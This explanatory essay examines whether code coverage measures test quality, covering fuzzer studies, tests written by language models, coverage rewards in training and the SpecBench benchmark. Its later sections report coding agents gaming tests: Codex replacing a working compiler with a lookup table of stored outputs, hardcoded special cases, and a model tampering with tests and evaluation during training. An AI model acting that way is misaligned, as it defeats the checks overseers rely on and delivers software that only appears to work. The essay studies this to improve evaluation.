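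*On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) examines whether the fuzzer with the most coverage also finds the most bugs. The researchers ran each of ten fuzzers on 24 open-source C programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours per program. The runs took about 13 years of processor time and produced 341,595 bug reports, which the researchers reduced to 235 distinct bugs.

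As the runs progressed, coverage and bugs found had an average correlation of 0.91, but both totals can only rise, so they would correlate even if they had little to do with each other. When the researchers ranked the fuzzers on each program by branches covered and by bugs found, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.50. When two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one that covered more branches found fewer bugs on roughly 11% of programs.

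They also found that bugs kept appearing after coverage had nearly stopped rising. They cite an earlier experiment by Wei and others, in which random testing found more than half of the bugs while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%. Testing that stopped at 90% coverage would have missed those bugs.

A later study, *In Bugs We Trust?* (2026), makes coverage look better. Madadi, Lee and colleagues suspected that bug counts were too noisy to rank fuzzers consistently, so they repeatedly split the test programs into random halves and compared the fuzzers' rankings on the two halves.

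| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | 2022 data | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Magma is a separate collection of programs to which its creators added 138 known bugs. In the 2022 data, coverage was much better than bug counts at predicting how fuzzers would rank by bugs found on other programs. On Magma, the two were about equally good. The modest agreement in the 2022 study therefore seems to be due in large part to the scarcity of bugs, and coverage is a reasonable basis for choosing a fuzzer.

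A fuzzer can safely pursue coverage partly because it doesn't control what counts as a failure. In Böhme and colleagues' experiment, a tool called AddressSanitizer added checks for memory misuse to each program during compilation. A fuzzer can't gain coverage by weakening those checks, so the same checks apply to every new input. It also keeps running new inputs through code it has already covered, while the targeted suites in the Risks study excluded any test that added no coverage.

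However, this oracle is narrow. A fuzzer could run the delivery function for a year without detecting that it undercharges express customers, because a wrong price doesn't cause a crash.

### Target or supplement

Gay and colleagues conclude that coverage works better as a supplement to another testing method than as a target. The results for the filtered random suites on the avionics systems support this, as does Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which choosing tests for coverage beat choosing them at random. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for software, similarly recommends using coverage alongside test results in rewards for test generation, although this is design advice and not an experimental result.

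The docking and infusion systems are a clear exception. Coverage used as a supplement can only select from the tests another method produces, and random testing produced almost nothing useful for these systems. Fuzzers avoid this problem by using coverage as a filter repeatedly. Each input they keep brings them closer to code that a new random input would probably never reach.

The Risks study also varied both the generator and whether tests were targeted at coverage. The targeted tests came from a model checker that tends to produce short tests with default values, while the filtered tests came from a random generator. The model checker's tendency could therefore account for much of the difference, and Gay and colleagues say that how a tool generates tests matters more than what it maximizes. They suggest encouraging tools to produce longer tests. A useful experiment would keep the model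 checker's tests, randomize every input the goal doesn't depend on, add several random steps, and measure detection again. If detection rose to the level of the filtered suites, the target itself would not be the problem.

Evidence suggests that lost effects occur in ordinary software as well as avionics. *Increasing the Effectiveness of Automatically Generated Tests* reports that search-based tools for testing classes usually reach high coverage but often find fewer faults than they could because the tests have no access to the relevant values. *Revealing Regressions* found that simple changes to which values the tests check improved detection of regressions (new faults in code that used to work) by 35.7% on average.

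These tools also typically write assertions by recording what the program did when they generated the test, so, like a tester who works from the code, they record any faulty behavior as correct. The Risks study avoided this limitation by supplying correct answers.

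## Coverage of tests written by language models

Unlike a tool that records a program's output as the expected result, a language model can write a test that the program fails. It may infer what a function is supposed to do from the function's name and comments, and from the large amount of other code it was trained on. Given `delivery_fee` with the faulty express line, a model might still give 15 as the expected fee for a small express order, since delivery charges are usually added together.

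Typically, a developer or an agent gives the model the code to test, runs the tests it writes, and sends back compiler errors, failures or uncovered lines for another attempt. Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 178 studies in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* and found that this feedback helps to produce tests that run, but that its effect on assertions and fault detection varies between studies. Most researchers still judge the tests by coverage. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) list 16 earlier evaluations in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*. Fifteen report coverage, four measure the detection of real bugs, and only one accounts for the possibility that the code given to the model is faulty.

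### Comparing suites and comparing models

Zhao and colleagues examined whether the conclusions of Inozemtseva and Holmes's 2014 study hold for tests written by language models. They took 318 Java methods from Defects4J, which has a faulty and a corrected version of each. They used 11 models and ran two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, giving 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one suite for each version of each method, which produced 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests in total. They counted a suite as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the faulty one.

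In the main experiment, the models saw the corrected code. This corresponds to regression testing, with the faulty version playing the part of a later mistake. The researchers then compared coverage with bug detection in three ways:

- Pooled: they drew 100 suites at random from all the models, noted the average coverage and the share of bugs detected, and repeated this 1,000 times.
- Within one model: they did the same using only that model's suites.
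- Across models: they reduced each of the 13 settings to a single data point, its average coverage and its share of bugs detected.

These are the correlations (ordinary correlation coefficients, not Kendall's τ):

| Coverage measure | Pooled | Within one model | Across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 0.37 | usually below 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Branch | 0.39 | usually below 0.2 | 0.86 |
| Modified condition | 0.38 | usually below 0.2 | 0.57 |

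Average branch coverage is very useful for choosing a model to write regression tests, but coverage does little to predict which of a given model's suites will catch a bug.

The "weak coverage hypothesis" of Groce and colleagues plausibly explains the difference. They expect coverage to predict fault detection when a common cause improves both. A more capable model probably reaches more branches and also writes better assertions. Within one model, capability is constant, and the main thing that varies is the method under test, because each model wrote only one suite per method. So if a model covered method A better than method B, it was hardly more likely to catch the bug in A than the one in B. This result doesn't show which of two suites for the same method is better.

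The within-model correlations probably understate the relation somewhat, because the ceiling that Chen and colleagues described for correlations with a yes-or-no outcome applies here. Averages over random draws correlate about as strongly as the individual values behind them, and one of those values is whether the suite caught the bug.

The correlation of 0.86 is also uncertain. With 13 data points, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.96, and the points aren't fully independent because several models come from the same developer. The result also depends on how the researchers averaged. When they pooled all branches across the methods, which gave large methods more weight, the correlation fell to 0.54 and was no longer statistically significant.

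Suite size doesn't seem to explain the correlation. When Zhao and colleagues kept only 5 or 10 random tests from each suite, the correlation for branch coverage stayed at 0.86, but it fell to 0.68 with 3 tests. They suggest that size mattered more in 2014 because the suites studied then were arbitrary subsets of a project's tests, while a language model writes roughly as many tests as a method seems to need. Mutation scores ranked the models no better than branch coverage did, also with a correlation of 0.86.

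### When the model reads faulty code

Zhao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same models, methods and prompts, but with the faulty versions as input. The correlation between coverage and bug detection was now weak in all three views, including across models.

They illustrate the reason with `StringUtils.equals`, a method from a widely used Java library that checks whether two pieces of text are the same. Java has several types of text, among them `String` and `StringBuilder`, and the method should return true whenever the characters match, whatever the types. This is the faulty version, with shortened names:

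```java
static boolean equals(CharSequence a, CharSequence b) {
    if (a == b) return true;
    if (a == null || b == null) return false;
    return a.equals(b);
}
```

The last line is the mistake. It uses `String`'s `equals` method, which returns false for anything that isn't also a `String`. The corrected version compares the characters instead.

Given the corrected code, the model asserted that "abc" equals a `StringBuilder` containing "abc", but given the faulty code, it asserted that they are not equal. The second test used the input that exposes the bug and based its expected result on the faulty code.

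Both assertions give the same coverage because the call is the same. Three more calls, one with the same object twice, one with a null on the left and one with a null on the right, bring the suite to full statement, branch and MC/DC coverage of the faulty method. All four tests pass with the wrong assertion, but one fails with the right assertion, and that failure is the only sign of the bug.

When an agent tests a program it has written, a test may fail because the program is wrong. If the agent must keep working until the tests pass, it can either correct the program or reverse the assertion, and coverage may be 100% either way. Zhao and colleagues point out a related problem with mutation testing. It requires a suite that passes on the original program, so calculating a score for faulty code would mean discarding the tests that expose the bug.

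Models don't always copy a fault in the code into their tests. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models that saw faulty code still wrote some tests that exposed the fault, although far fewer than when they saw the corrected code. Their own study used models well behind the best of late 2026, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and gave them only the code and its surroundings. An agent usually also has the user's request, which gives it another source of information about the correct behavior. Zhao and colleagues leave tests written from specifications to future work, so how much the request restores the value of coverage is unknown.

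### Coverage near 100%

Newer models often reach full coverage on small programs, but their tests can still differ in how well they detect faults. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) examined tests that ten configurations of recent models wrote for 100 Python classes, using four different prompts. In all 40 combinations of model and prompt, the median suite had 100% line and branch coverage. Mutation scores varied more and correlated only weakly with coverage (0.11 for lines and 0.10 for branches).

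A measure that gives nearly every suite the same value cannot tell the suites apart. Suppose that each extra point of coverage raises the mutation score by b points on average, that coverage has a standard deviation of s, and that everything else affecting the score adds variation with a standard deviation of e. The correlation is then

r = bs ÷ √(b²s² + e²).

Suppose each extra point of coverage improves the outcome by 0.9 points on average (b = 0.9), with a residual standard deviation of 8 points (e = 8). If coverage varies widely between suites, with a standard deviation of 20 points (s = 20), the correlation between coverage and the outcome is 0.91. If nearly every suite is close to 100% coverage and s is 1 point, the correlation is only 0.11, even though an extra point of coverage brings the same benefit.

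One group in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking on one of the prompts, averaged 89% line coverage, clearly below the ceiling. It also had the lowest average mutation score, 84%. The published averages for line coverage and mutation score correlate at about 0.49 across the 40 groups, but at only 0.08 without this one. This fits the idea that low coverage is a warning sign but high coverage is not very informative, although one group is slim evidence.

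The study by Al-Ahmad and colleagues is compatible with the strong correlation across models that Zhao and colleagues found. It calculated correlations across individual suites, so its closest counterpart is the pooled analysis, where statement coverage and mutation score correlated at 0.36. The 0.86 correlation is between averages for whole models, on methods from large projects where average coverage still differed enough to be informative. If better models bring those averages close to 100% too, branch coverage will probably become less useful for ranking them.

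These results cover only the suites that completed mutation testing. Al-Ahmad and colleagues excluded the rest, roughly half of the 4,000, which often failed because they could not import the class. DeepSeek's models had some of the highest mutation scores but produced usable suites for only about 17% of the classes. Suites with more lines tended to have lower mutation scores, with a correlation of −0.39, perhaps because harder classes led the models to write more.

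Tests can reach full coverage and also be strong if the generator targets another measure as well, such as mutation score. *Testuary* (2026) describes a system that merges several test suites written by a language model, then has an agent fill the remaining gaps in coverage and mutation score. The system reached more than 99.9% line and branch coverage on average, and a mutation score of 98.6%.

### Inputs and errors that the tests leave out

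Average coverage and mutation scores don't show what kind of behavior a test suite has missed. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in 14,320 test files that four models wrote for 895 complicated Java functions. They listed the special values that each parameter could take, such as null (no object) or a negative number, and checked whether the tests used them. They also disabled or changed specific parts of each function to see whether a test would fail.

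| What a test should do | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Use both true and false for a yes-or-no parameter | about 93% |
| Use an empty text or list | 39% |
| Use null | 35% |
| Use a negative number | 24% |
| Notice that the code for unlisted cases no longer does anything | 31% |
| Notice that the code for handling an error no longer does anything | 10% |
| Notice a changed return value | 84% |
| Notice a changed type of error | 63% |

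The last two rows count only code that the tests reached. Together, the results suggest that the models mostly tested ordinary inputs and normal operation (the "happy path") and checked ordinary results fairly well.

A coverage report would reveal some of these omissions, such as error-handling code that no test runs. Missing inputs are harder to detect. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a function starts by checking whether an object is null or empty:

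```java
if (name == null || name.isEmpty())
```

An empty name and a normal name together take both branches, so they complete branch coverage without a null. MC/DC also requires a test in which the null check alone makes the decision true. But if the programmer forgot the null check, MC/DC has no null condition to cover, and a suite without a null can reach 100% coverage even though the function crashes on null.

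The figures for inputs are probably too low, because the analysis could not determine the value of 29% of the arguments in the tests. The omissions also depend heavily on prompting and aren't a fixed limit of the model: GPT-5.4 used null in 33% of the applicable cases when it wrote the tests directly and in 66% when it first made a plan. Complexity doesn't fully explain the omissions, since the two models that Shi and colleagues also ran on 700 simple functions still often left out negative and empty values.

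Shi and colleagues found wrong assertions in 623 of the 14,320 test files, or about 4%. They assumed that the original function was correct and called an assertion wrong if it disagreed with that function. Their count therefore excludes errors like the one in `StringUtils`, where the assertion is wrong because it agrees with faulty code.

### Tests with stand-ins for real components

Code that depends on a database or a payment service is awkward to test, so programmers often replace the real component with a mock, a stand-in that returns a fixed answer. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but the tests no longer show whether the parts work together.

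Suppose the shop has a `checkout` function that adds the delivery fee to the order total, and a model writes this test:

```python
def checkout(total, member, express):
    return total + delivery_fee(total, express, member)

def test_checkout():
    with patch("shop.delivery_fee", return_value=5):
        assert checkout(20, True, False) == 25
```

The programmer has swapped `member` and `express`, so a member who orders standard delivery pays for express and is charged 35 instead of 25. The test passes because the stand-in returns 5 regardless of its arguments. This test covers all of `checkout`, and the four earlier tests cover all of `delivery_fee`. Every test has an exact assertion, but none runs the two functions together.

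Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined 169,361 commits from 2025 that added or modified tests in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. They identified mocks by searching the new test code for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". Coding agents added mocks in 36% of their test commits, compared with 26% of other test commits.

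Much of that gap seems to come from differences between projects. In the 179 repositories with the most agent activity, agents added mocks in a median of 36% of test commits and other committers in 28%, a small effect by the researchers' measure. In 282 repositories with less agent activity, the medians were 27% and 24%, a negligible effect. Some of the other commits may also contain unlabeled AI-written tests, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

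Hora and Robbes counted mocks but did not measure coverage or fault detection, so their study doesn't show that agents' tests miss more bugs. It does suggest that an agent with a coverage target could use mocks to reach it more easily. A mock can return whatever value makes the code take an uncovered branch, so the agent doesn't have to find out how the real component could produce that value. Asking that kind of question exposed the inertia error on the HETE-2 satellite.

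### Training models to raise coverage

In all of these studies, the models had finished training before anyone measured the coverage of their tests. Reinforcement learning can make coverage part of training. The model writes tests, a tool runs and scores them, and the training makes tests like the high-scoring ones more likely. *PyTester* (2024), an early example, rewarded tests for having valid syntax, running correctly on a reference program, and covering a larger share of that program's lines.

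Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, describe two more recent methods. TestCTRL uses a learned coverage reward, which presumably means that a trained model estimates the coverage. An optimizer could then exploit errors in the estimate as well as the gap between coverage and fault detection. The other method, from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TestDecision*, has the model write one test at a time and rewards each for the coverage it adds. For a new test t and the existing tests T, that is

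reward = C(P, T ∪ {t}) − C(P, T).

Rewarding tests only for new coverage discourages repetition, but it also gives no credit for testing the same code in a more revealing way. Under branch coverage, the first three delivery tests would earn 3/6, 1/6 and 2/6. Test 4 would earn nothing, although it is the only one that catches the code that waives the fee for every member. Deleting all the assertions would not change any of the rewards.

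Coverage rewards are also used in hardware design. *CHORUS* (2026) trains models to write testbenches, programs that feed inputs to a simulated chip. A testbench that runs and produces a valid coverage report earns 1 plus its coverage, and any other earns 0. The reward does not include a term for checking the chip's outputs, but the training concerns only the choice of inputs. The researchers compared the trained models by their scores and coverage.

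One team did see its coverage reward push a model in an unwanted direction. *CVeDRL*, a method for training models to check code with unit tests, began with a reward proportional to coverage. According to *CVeDRL* (2026), the model then favored happy-path tests and overlooked many boundary conditions. The team blamed the weak incentive to keep exploring at high coverage, and replaced the reward with

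r = (e^(αc) − 1) ÷ (e^α − 1),

where c is coverage and α controls how steeply the reward rises near the end. With α = 5, for example, going from 90% to 100% coverage adds 0.40 to the reward instead of 0.10. The team reports more balanced suites that put more effort into logic that is hard to reach. But two suites with equal coverage still earn equal rewards, so the new formula cannot favor a test of exactly 50 over a test of 60 if both take the same branches.

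Huang and colleagues left coverage out of their reward because they expected models to game it. Their example is an assertion that a function does not return null, which runs the code but barely checks it. They did not test this expectation by training a model on coverage. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, notes more generally that rewarding one property of tests doesn't establish that another has improved.

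Some of Huang and colleagues' results do show coverage and fault detection moving in opposite directions, though with a different reward. One of their comparison models, with 4 billion parameters, trained mostly on mutation score and partly on the share of its tests that passed on the correct program. On two of the five benchmarks, this happened:

| Benchmark | Statement coverage | Faults detected | Tests that pass on the correct program |
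|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 24.5% → 25.7% | 11.6% → 10.0% | 13.8% → 21.2% |
| TestGenEval-Lite | 18.6% → 22.9% | 16.6% → 13.6% | 46.7% → 76.7% |

The faults in CodeContests are real mistakes from programming contests, while those in TestGenEval-Lite are mutants. The model may have learned to write safer assertions, which would let more tests pass but catch fewer faults. The changes are small, however, and both coverage and fault detection rose on the benchmark most similar to the training data.

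No published study seems to show that fault detection falls, or stops improving, while a coverage reward drives coverage up. To test for this, researchers could save a model at intervals during training and measure its coverage, its detection of real faults and the share of its tests with meaningful assertions. Both coverage and fault detection would probably rise at first, because more of the tests would run and the model would still tend to write assertions. A coverage reward does nothing to preserve that tendency, so a short training run might miss a later decline in fault detection.

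## Programs written to pass a known set of tests

In the experiments on test generation, the program stayed the same and the optimizer wrote the tests. Coding agents often do the reverse, editing a program until it passes a set of tests they were given. If the agent can read the tests, it can write a program that does little except pass them.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such programs do on tests that the agent never saw. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent gets a written specification, some skeleton code and a set of visible tests that it can run repeatedly. The researchers use the held-out tests only to judge the result.

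Most visible tests check one feature at a time, while most held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether a query can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A held-out test does all three in one query. The specification already calls for such combinations, and the researchers' own solution to each task passes both sets. For a program c, they define the gap as

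Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c),

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test is the share of held-out tests.

The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. Nearly all of them scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's two scores was about 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organized its repeated attempts. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. The best agents of late 2026 may therefore do better than these.

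The gap also grew with task size. Its 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² of 0.21), and some small tasks were hard to get right.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues suggest that large programs have more ways for features to interact. But the larger tasks also had far fewer visible tests for their size:

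| Size of the researchers' solution | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

The results therefore don't show whether agents do worse on long tasks as such or on thinly tested ones.

Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) similarly found that refining bug fixes for Python projects against tests resolved some additional issues but also produced more fixes that worked only for those tests.

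SpecBench calls Δ the "reward hacking gap", which is reasonable if reward hacking means any high score on a proxy that misses the goal. *Countdown-Code* (2026) defines the term more narrowly and warns that passing visible tests while failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. Its monitor checks for values copied from the visible tests or fixed answers that would not work on other inputs. A program can also have a large gap because the combined features are hard to build, and a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

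### Stored answers and special cases

The most extreme program came from a task to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognized each test program, looked up the output and produced code that printed it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. The search procedure discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

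Would a coverage requirement have stopped this? SpecBench measured only pass rates, not structural coverage, so the answers below are derivations, not experimental results. A lookup version of the delivery function for Tests 1 and 3 could look like this:

```python
ANSWERS = {(60, True, True): 10, (60, False, False): 5}

def delivery_fee(total, member, express):
    return ANSWERS[total, member, express]
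```

It crashes on every other order. But a single test runs both of its statements, and it contains no decisions for branch coverage or MC/DC to count. If Tests 1 and 3 are the only visible tests, it compares with the correct function as follows:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Statement | Branch | MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | 2/2 | 7/8 = 88% | 5/6 = 83% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Lookup table | 2/2 | 2/2 = 100% | No decisions | No decisions |

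A rule of 100% coverage would reject the correct function and accept the table.

The actual lookup compiler must have contained a few loops and comparisons to find the right entry. Most of its 2,900 lines would not count toward coverage, because the stored outputs are data, not executable statements. The visible tests would probably run nearly all of the remaining code but a smaller share of the genuine compiler, which had to handle many language features. Adding coverage to the search score would then have increased the lookup compiler's lead.

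An agent can also write the answers as a chain of special cases. This version passes all four delivery tests:

```python
def delivery_fee(total, member, express):
    if (total, member, express) == (60, True, True):
        return 10
    if (total, member, express) == (60, False, False):
        return 5
    if (total, member, express) == (20, True, False):
        return 5
    return 0
```

The four tests run all seven statements, take all six branch outcomes and achieve full MC/DC on the three conditions. This is no coincidence, because the agent wrote each case for a test that runs it. Even if the program has a separate case for each of k tests and a final line that no test reaches, coverage is

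statements: 2k ÷ (2k + 1), branches: (2k − 1) ÷ 2k.

The C compiler task had 46 visible tests, for which both fractions come to about 99%.

MC/DC can be an obstacle if the agent writes the conditions out separately, as in `total == 60 and member and express`. The three cases then contain nine conditions, and the four tests show only one of them changing its decision on its own. (A tool that ignores conditions the program skips would count four.) Full MC/DC would require testing inputs that fail just one condition of a case, such as a non-member's express order of 60, for which the right fee is 15 and this program returns 0. But the agent can avoid this by comparing all three values at once, as in the code above, or by using a table.

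Outright memorization was rare in SpecBench, but milder forms may be common. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that an automated reviewer found overfitting to visible tests in 30% of a model's attempts at software tasks during training. Those attempts succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 60% overall, perhaps because the model resorted to special cases more often when it was stuck. The reviewer also found that the model sometimes tampered with the tests or the evaluation, which can make both pass rates and coverage figures meaningless.

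### Features that work only separately

A more common failure in SpecBench was a program whose features worked individually but not together. In the database task, agents often wrote separate code for joining, grouping and filtering. Each part passed its own tests, but the grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues don't consider this deliberate. An agent that fixes one failing test at a time can easily produce such a program.

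The delivery function can fail in the same way:

```python
def delivery_fee(total, member, express):
    if total <= 0:
        return 0
    if express:
        return 15
    if member and total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Suppose the visible tests check each feature separately:

| What the test checks | total, member, express | Right answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fee | 60, no, no | 5 | 5 |
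| Empty order | 0, no, no | 0 | 0 |
| Free delivery for members | 60, yes, no | 0 | 0 |
| Member with a small order | 20, yes, no | 5 | 5 |
| Express delivery | 60, no, yes | 15 | 15 |
| Membership and express together | 60, yes, yes | 10 | **15** |

The first five tests pass and give full statement, branch and MC/DC coverage. They also give full coverage of the correct function, so the coverage report doesn't distinguish between the two programs. Only the sixth test reveals the mistake, and it adds no coverage.

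Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision separately, so it can miss a mistake that depends on two outcomes occurring together. A program with 20 on/off features might have 40 branch outcomes, two for each feature. It would also have 190 pairs of features, any of which could conflict.

### Deleting code that the tests don't run

Deleting the delivery function's untested check for empty orders raised the function's coverage to 100%, and deleting untested code can do the same for a larger program. Suppose the visible tests run 80 of a program's 100 statements, and the other 20 do required work, such as saving a customer's order when the payment service is down. If the agent deletes those 20, coverage rises from 80% to 80/80 = 100%, but the program now loses orders during payment outages.

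The same arithmetic applies to lower targets. If the tests run e of n statements, the agent can reach a target t by deleting at least

n − e ÷ t

unexecuted statements. For a target of 90%, that means 12 statements. The agent could also add useless statements that the tests do run, but it would need

(tn − e) ÷ (1 − t)

of them, which is 100 in this case. New tests that ran just 10 more statements would be enough, but the agent can't add tests if the set is fixed. The coverage requirement then rewards it for removing code whether or not anyone needs it.

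Debloaters are programs that delete unused code to make software smaller and give attackers less to exploit. One of them, Cov, records which statements a set of tests runs and removes the rest. The remaining code should therefore have close to 100% statement coverage on those tests.

In *Large Language Models-Aided Program Debloating*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied Cov to 25 programs. They used about a tenth of each program's tests to guide the removal of code and the rest to judge the result. The reduced programs gave the right output on 57% of the unseen tests for ten common utilities, and on 64% for the other fifteen programs. In one utility, the tests that guided the removal included no tab character, so the debloaters removed the statement that recognized tabs as blank space. The function then returned whatever value happened to be in memory.

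More tests would have prevented much of this damage. When Lin and colleagues let the tool use all the tests, the programs gave the right output on 98% of them. That figure has limited meaning because the tool had already used the same tests to decide what to keep.

In *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) judged the result against a manual analysis of the code, not just tests. Two researchers independently identified the lines a program needed for a chosen function, and they agreed closely. On the ten programs that Cov could process, it wrongly removed an average of 55% of the needed lines.

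Cov often deleted error-handling code. In `mkdir`, which creates directories, it deleted the message users see when the operating system refuses the request. To run that code, a test would have to cause such a refusal, for example by using up the disk's capacity for new files. Bilal and colleagues argue that ordinary tests can't solve this problem because they vary the program's input but not its surroundings.

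Both studies show that the code that tests fail to run often includes required code. Neither shows that a coding agent would delete code to meet a coverage target, since the debloaters had instructions to delete code.

A coverage requirement can avoid rewarding the deletion of code by accepting justified gaps, as aviation's process does for deactivated code. *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software* lists several grounds for an exception, including defensive code that normal operation should never trigger and conditions too dangerous to create on the real system. Each exception needs a documented reason. If the agent writes the reasons, someone else has to check them, because otherwise exceptions become another easy way to raise the coverage figure.

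### Code that nobody wrote

An agent can reach 100% coverage by never writing the error handling, which produces the same program as deleting it. *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (Google Testing Blog, 2008) describes a function that can report success, a fatal error or a recoverable error. The code that calls it handles only the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Two tests, one for success and one for the fatal error, give 100% coverage. A third test, for the recoverable error, would expose the bug, but it looks redundant in the coverage report because it runs no new code.

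Missing code is common among real bugs:

- Basso, Moraes and colleagues, in *An Investigation of Java Faults Operators Derived from a Field Data Study*, classified 574 faults in six Java programs. The most frequent kinds were missing functionality (87 faults) and a missing "if" together with the statements it should control (85). The missing constructs in their list of common faults add up to 280, or 49% of all the faults.
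- Cotroneo, De Rosa and Liguori (2025), in *PyResBugs*, collected 5,007 Python bugs that testing had failed to catch before release. The two most common kinds were a missing parameter in a function call (10.8%) and a missing "if" with its statements (10.1%).
- *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey, reports that about 30% of the real faults in the Defects4J collection involve omitted code.

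These studies use different definitions, so their percentages are not directly comparable. In practice, coverage can expose some omissions. A missing parameter, for example, may crash the program as soon as a test runs the line. Omissions are harder to detect when a whole decision is absent, because coverage cannot require tests for the outcomes of a decision that isn't in the code.

Hemmati (2015), in *How Effective Are Code Coverage Criteria?*, looked for faults of this kind in five open-source projects. On average, tests could meet every standard coverage criterion, including those based on how values move through the program, and still miss 15% of the faults. Most of the missed faults were due to missing logic.

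Aviation combines structural coverage with requirements-based tests. *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) notes that a missing feature may cause one of these tests to fail. This can happen only if someone wrote a test for the feature.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler under human supervision. Its developers checked it against a well-known collection of more than 900 C programs, and it passed them all. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues then ran it on SpecBench, where it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out tests. Almost all the failures involved invalid programs, which a compiler should reject. For example, it accepted one program that defined the same variable twice and another that assigned text to a numeric variable.

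The collection contained only valid programs. If the compiler's code has no check for a variable defined twice, full coverage of that code doesn't require a test with such a variable. The held-out score also understates the omission, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the collection that the compiler already passed. It passed 99 of the other 149, or 66%.

### Unrequested code

A coverage requirement is more useful against code that should not be there. Suppose an agent adds an offer that nobody asked for to the correct delivery function, just before the express rule:

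```python
    if total > 1000:
        fee = 0
```

All four delivery tests still pass, but none has a total above 1,000. Statement coverage falls to 9/10, branch coverage to 7/8 and MC/DC to 4/5. A reviewer who checks the uncovered code will find the offer, but without a coverage report the reviewer would have no reason to look, because all the tests pass.

This works because the offer has its own branch. The agent could instead replace `fee = 5` with `fee = 5 * (total <= 1000)`, which has nearly the same effect because Python treats true as 1 and false as 0 in multiplication. The tests would then cover every statement and branch outcome. Coverage measured with aviation's broader definition of a decision would still reveal the gap, because that definition includes this comparison. It would miss the gap if the agent took the fee from a table of order sizes, which needs no Boolean expression.

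The tests may also run unrequested code without checking its effects. An agent could make the function write every customer's order to a public file, and a test that checked only the fee would pass. *Covered Is Not Checked* (2026) proposes finding such gaps by changing what a covered branch does and checking whether any test fails. This can reveal a branch whose result no test checks, but a test of the fee would still pass if the extra file were the only problem.

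A rule of 100% coverage therefore reliably excludes only statements that the tests never run and, with branch coverage, branch outcomes that they never take. The generator may meet the rule without improving its work, depending on what else it can change.

### Who controls the tests, the program and the measurement

A requirement binds a generator if the generator can't meet it through a change that makes the result worse or leaves it no better. The main arrangements differ as follows:

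| Who controls the tests | Who controls the program | Who controls the measurement | Does the requirement bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else, with a fixed set | Generator | Someone else | Only against unexecuted code. The generator can delete useful code or store answers |
| Generator | Someone else | Someone else | It forces the tests to run the whole program, but not to check the results |
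| Generator | Generator | Someone else | Hardly. The generator can delete code or write tests without assertions |
| Someone else, who bases them on requirements and investigates gaps | Generator | Someone else | Yes, for code that no requirement explains. Deleting required code should make a test fail |
| Anyone | Anyone | Generator | No. The figure may not describe the real tests and program |

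The fourth arrangement is close to aviation's process, and its protection is only as complete as the requirements and their tests. An agent that can read each new test can add the expected answer to its table, so some tests need to stay hidden until the agent has finished.

Whoever can change the settings that exempt code from coverage has some control over the measurement, so a separate team should own those settings even if the agent can edit everything else.

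### Adding tests that combine features

If the visible tests are too narrow, one option is to give the agent better ones. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues tried this with three sets. The first checked features one at a time, the second added some combinations, and the third added combinations about as difficult as those in the held-out tests. They call the third set "full coverage", meaning coverage of features and their combinations, not of statements or branches.

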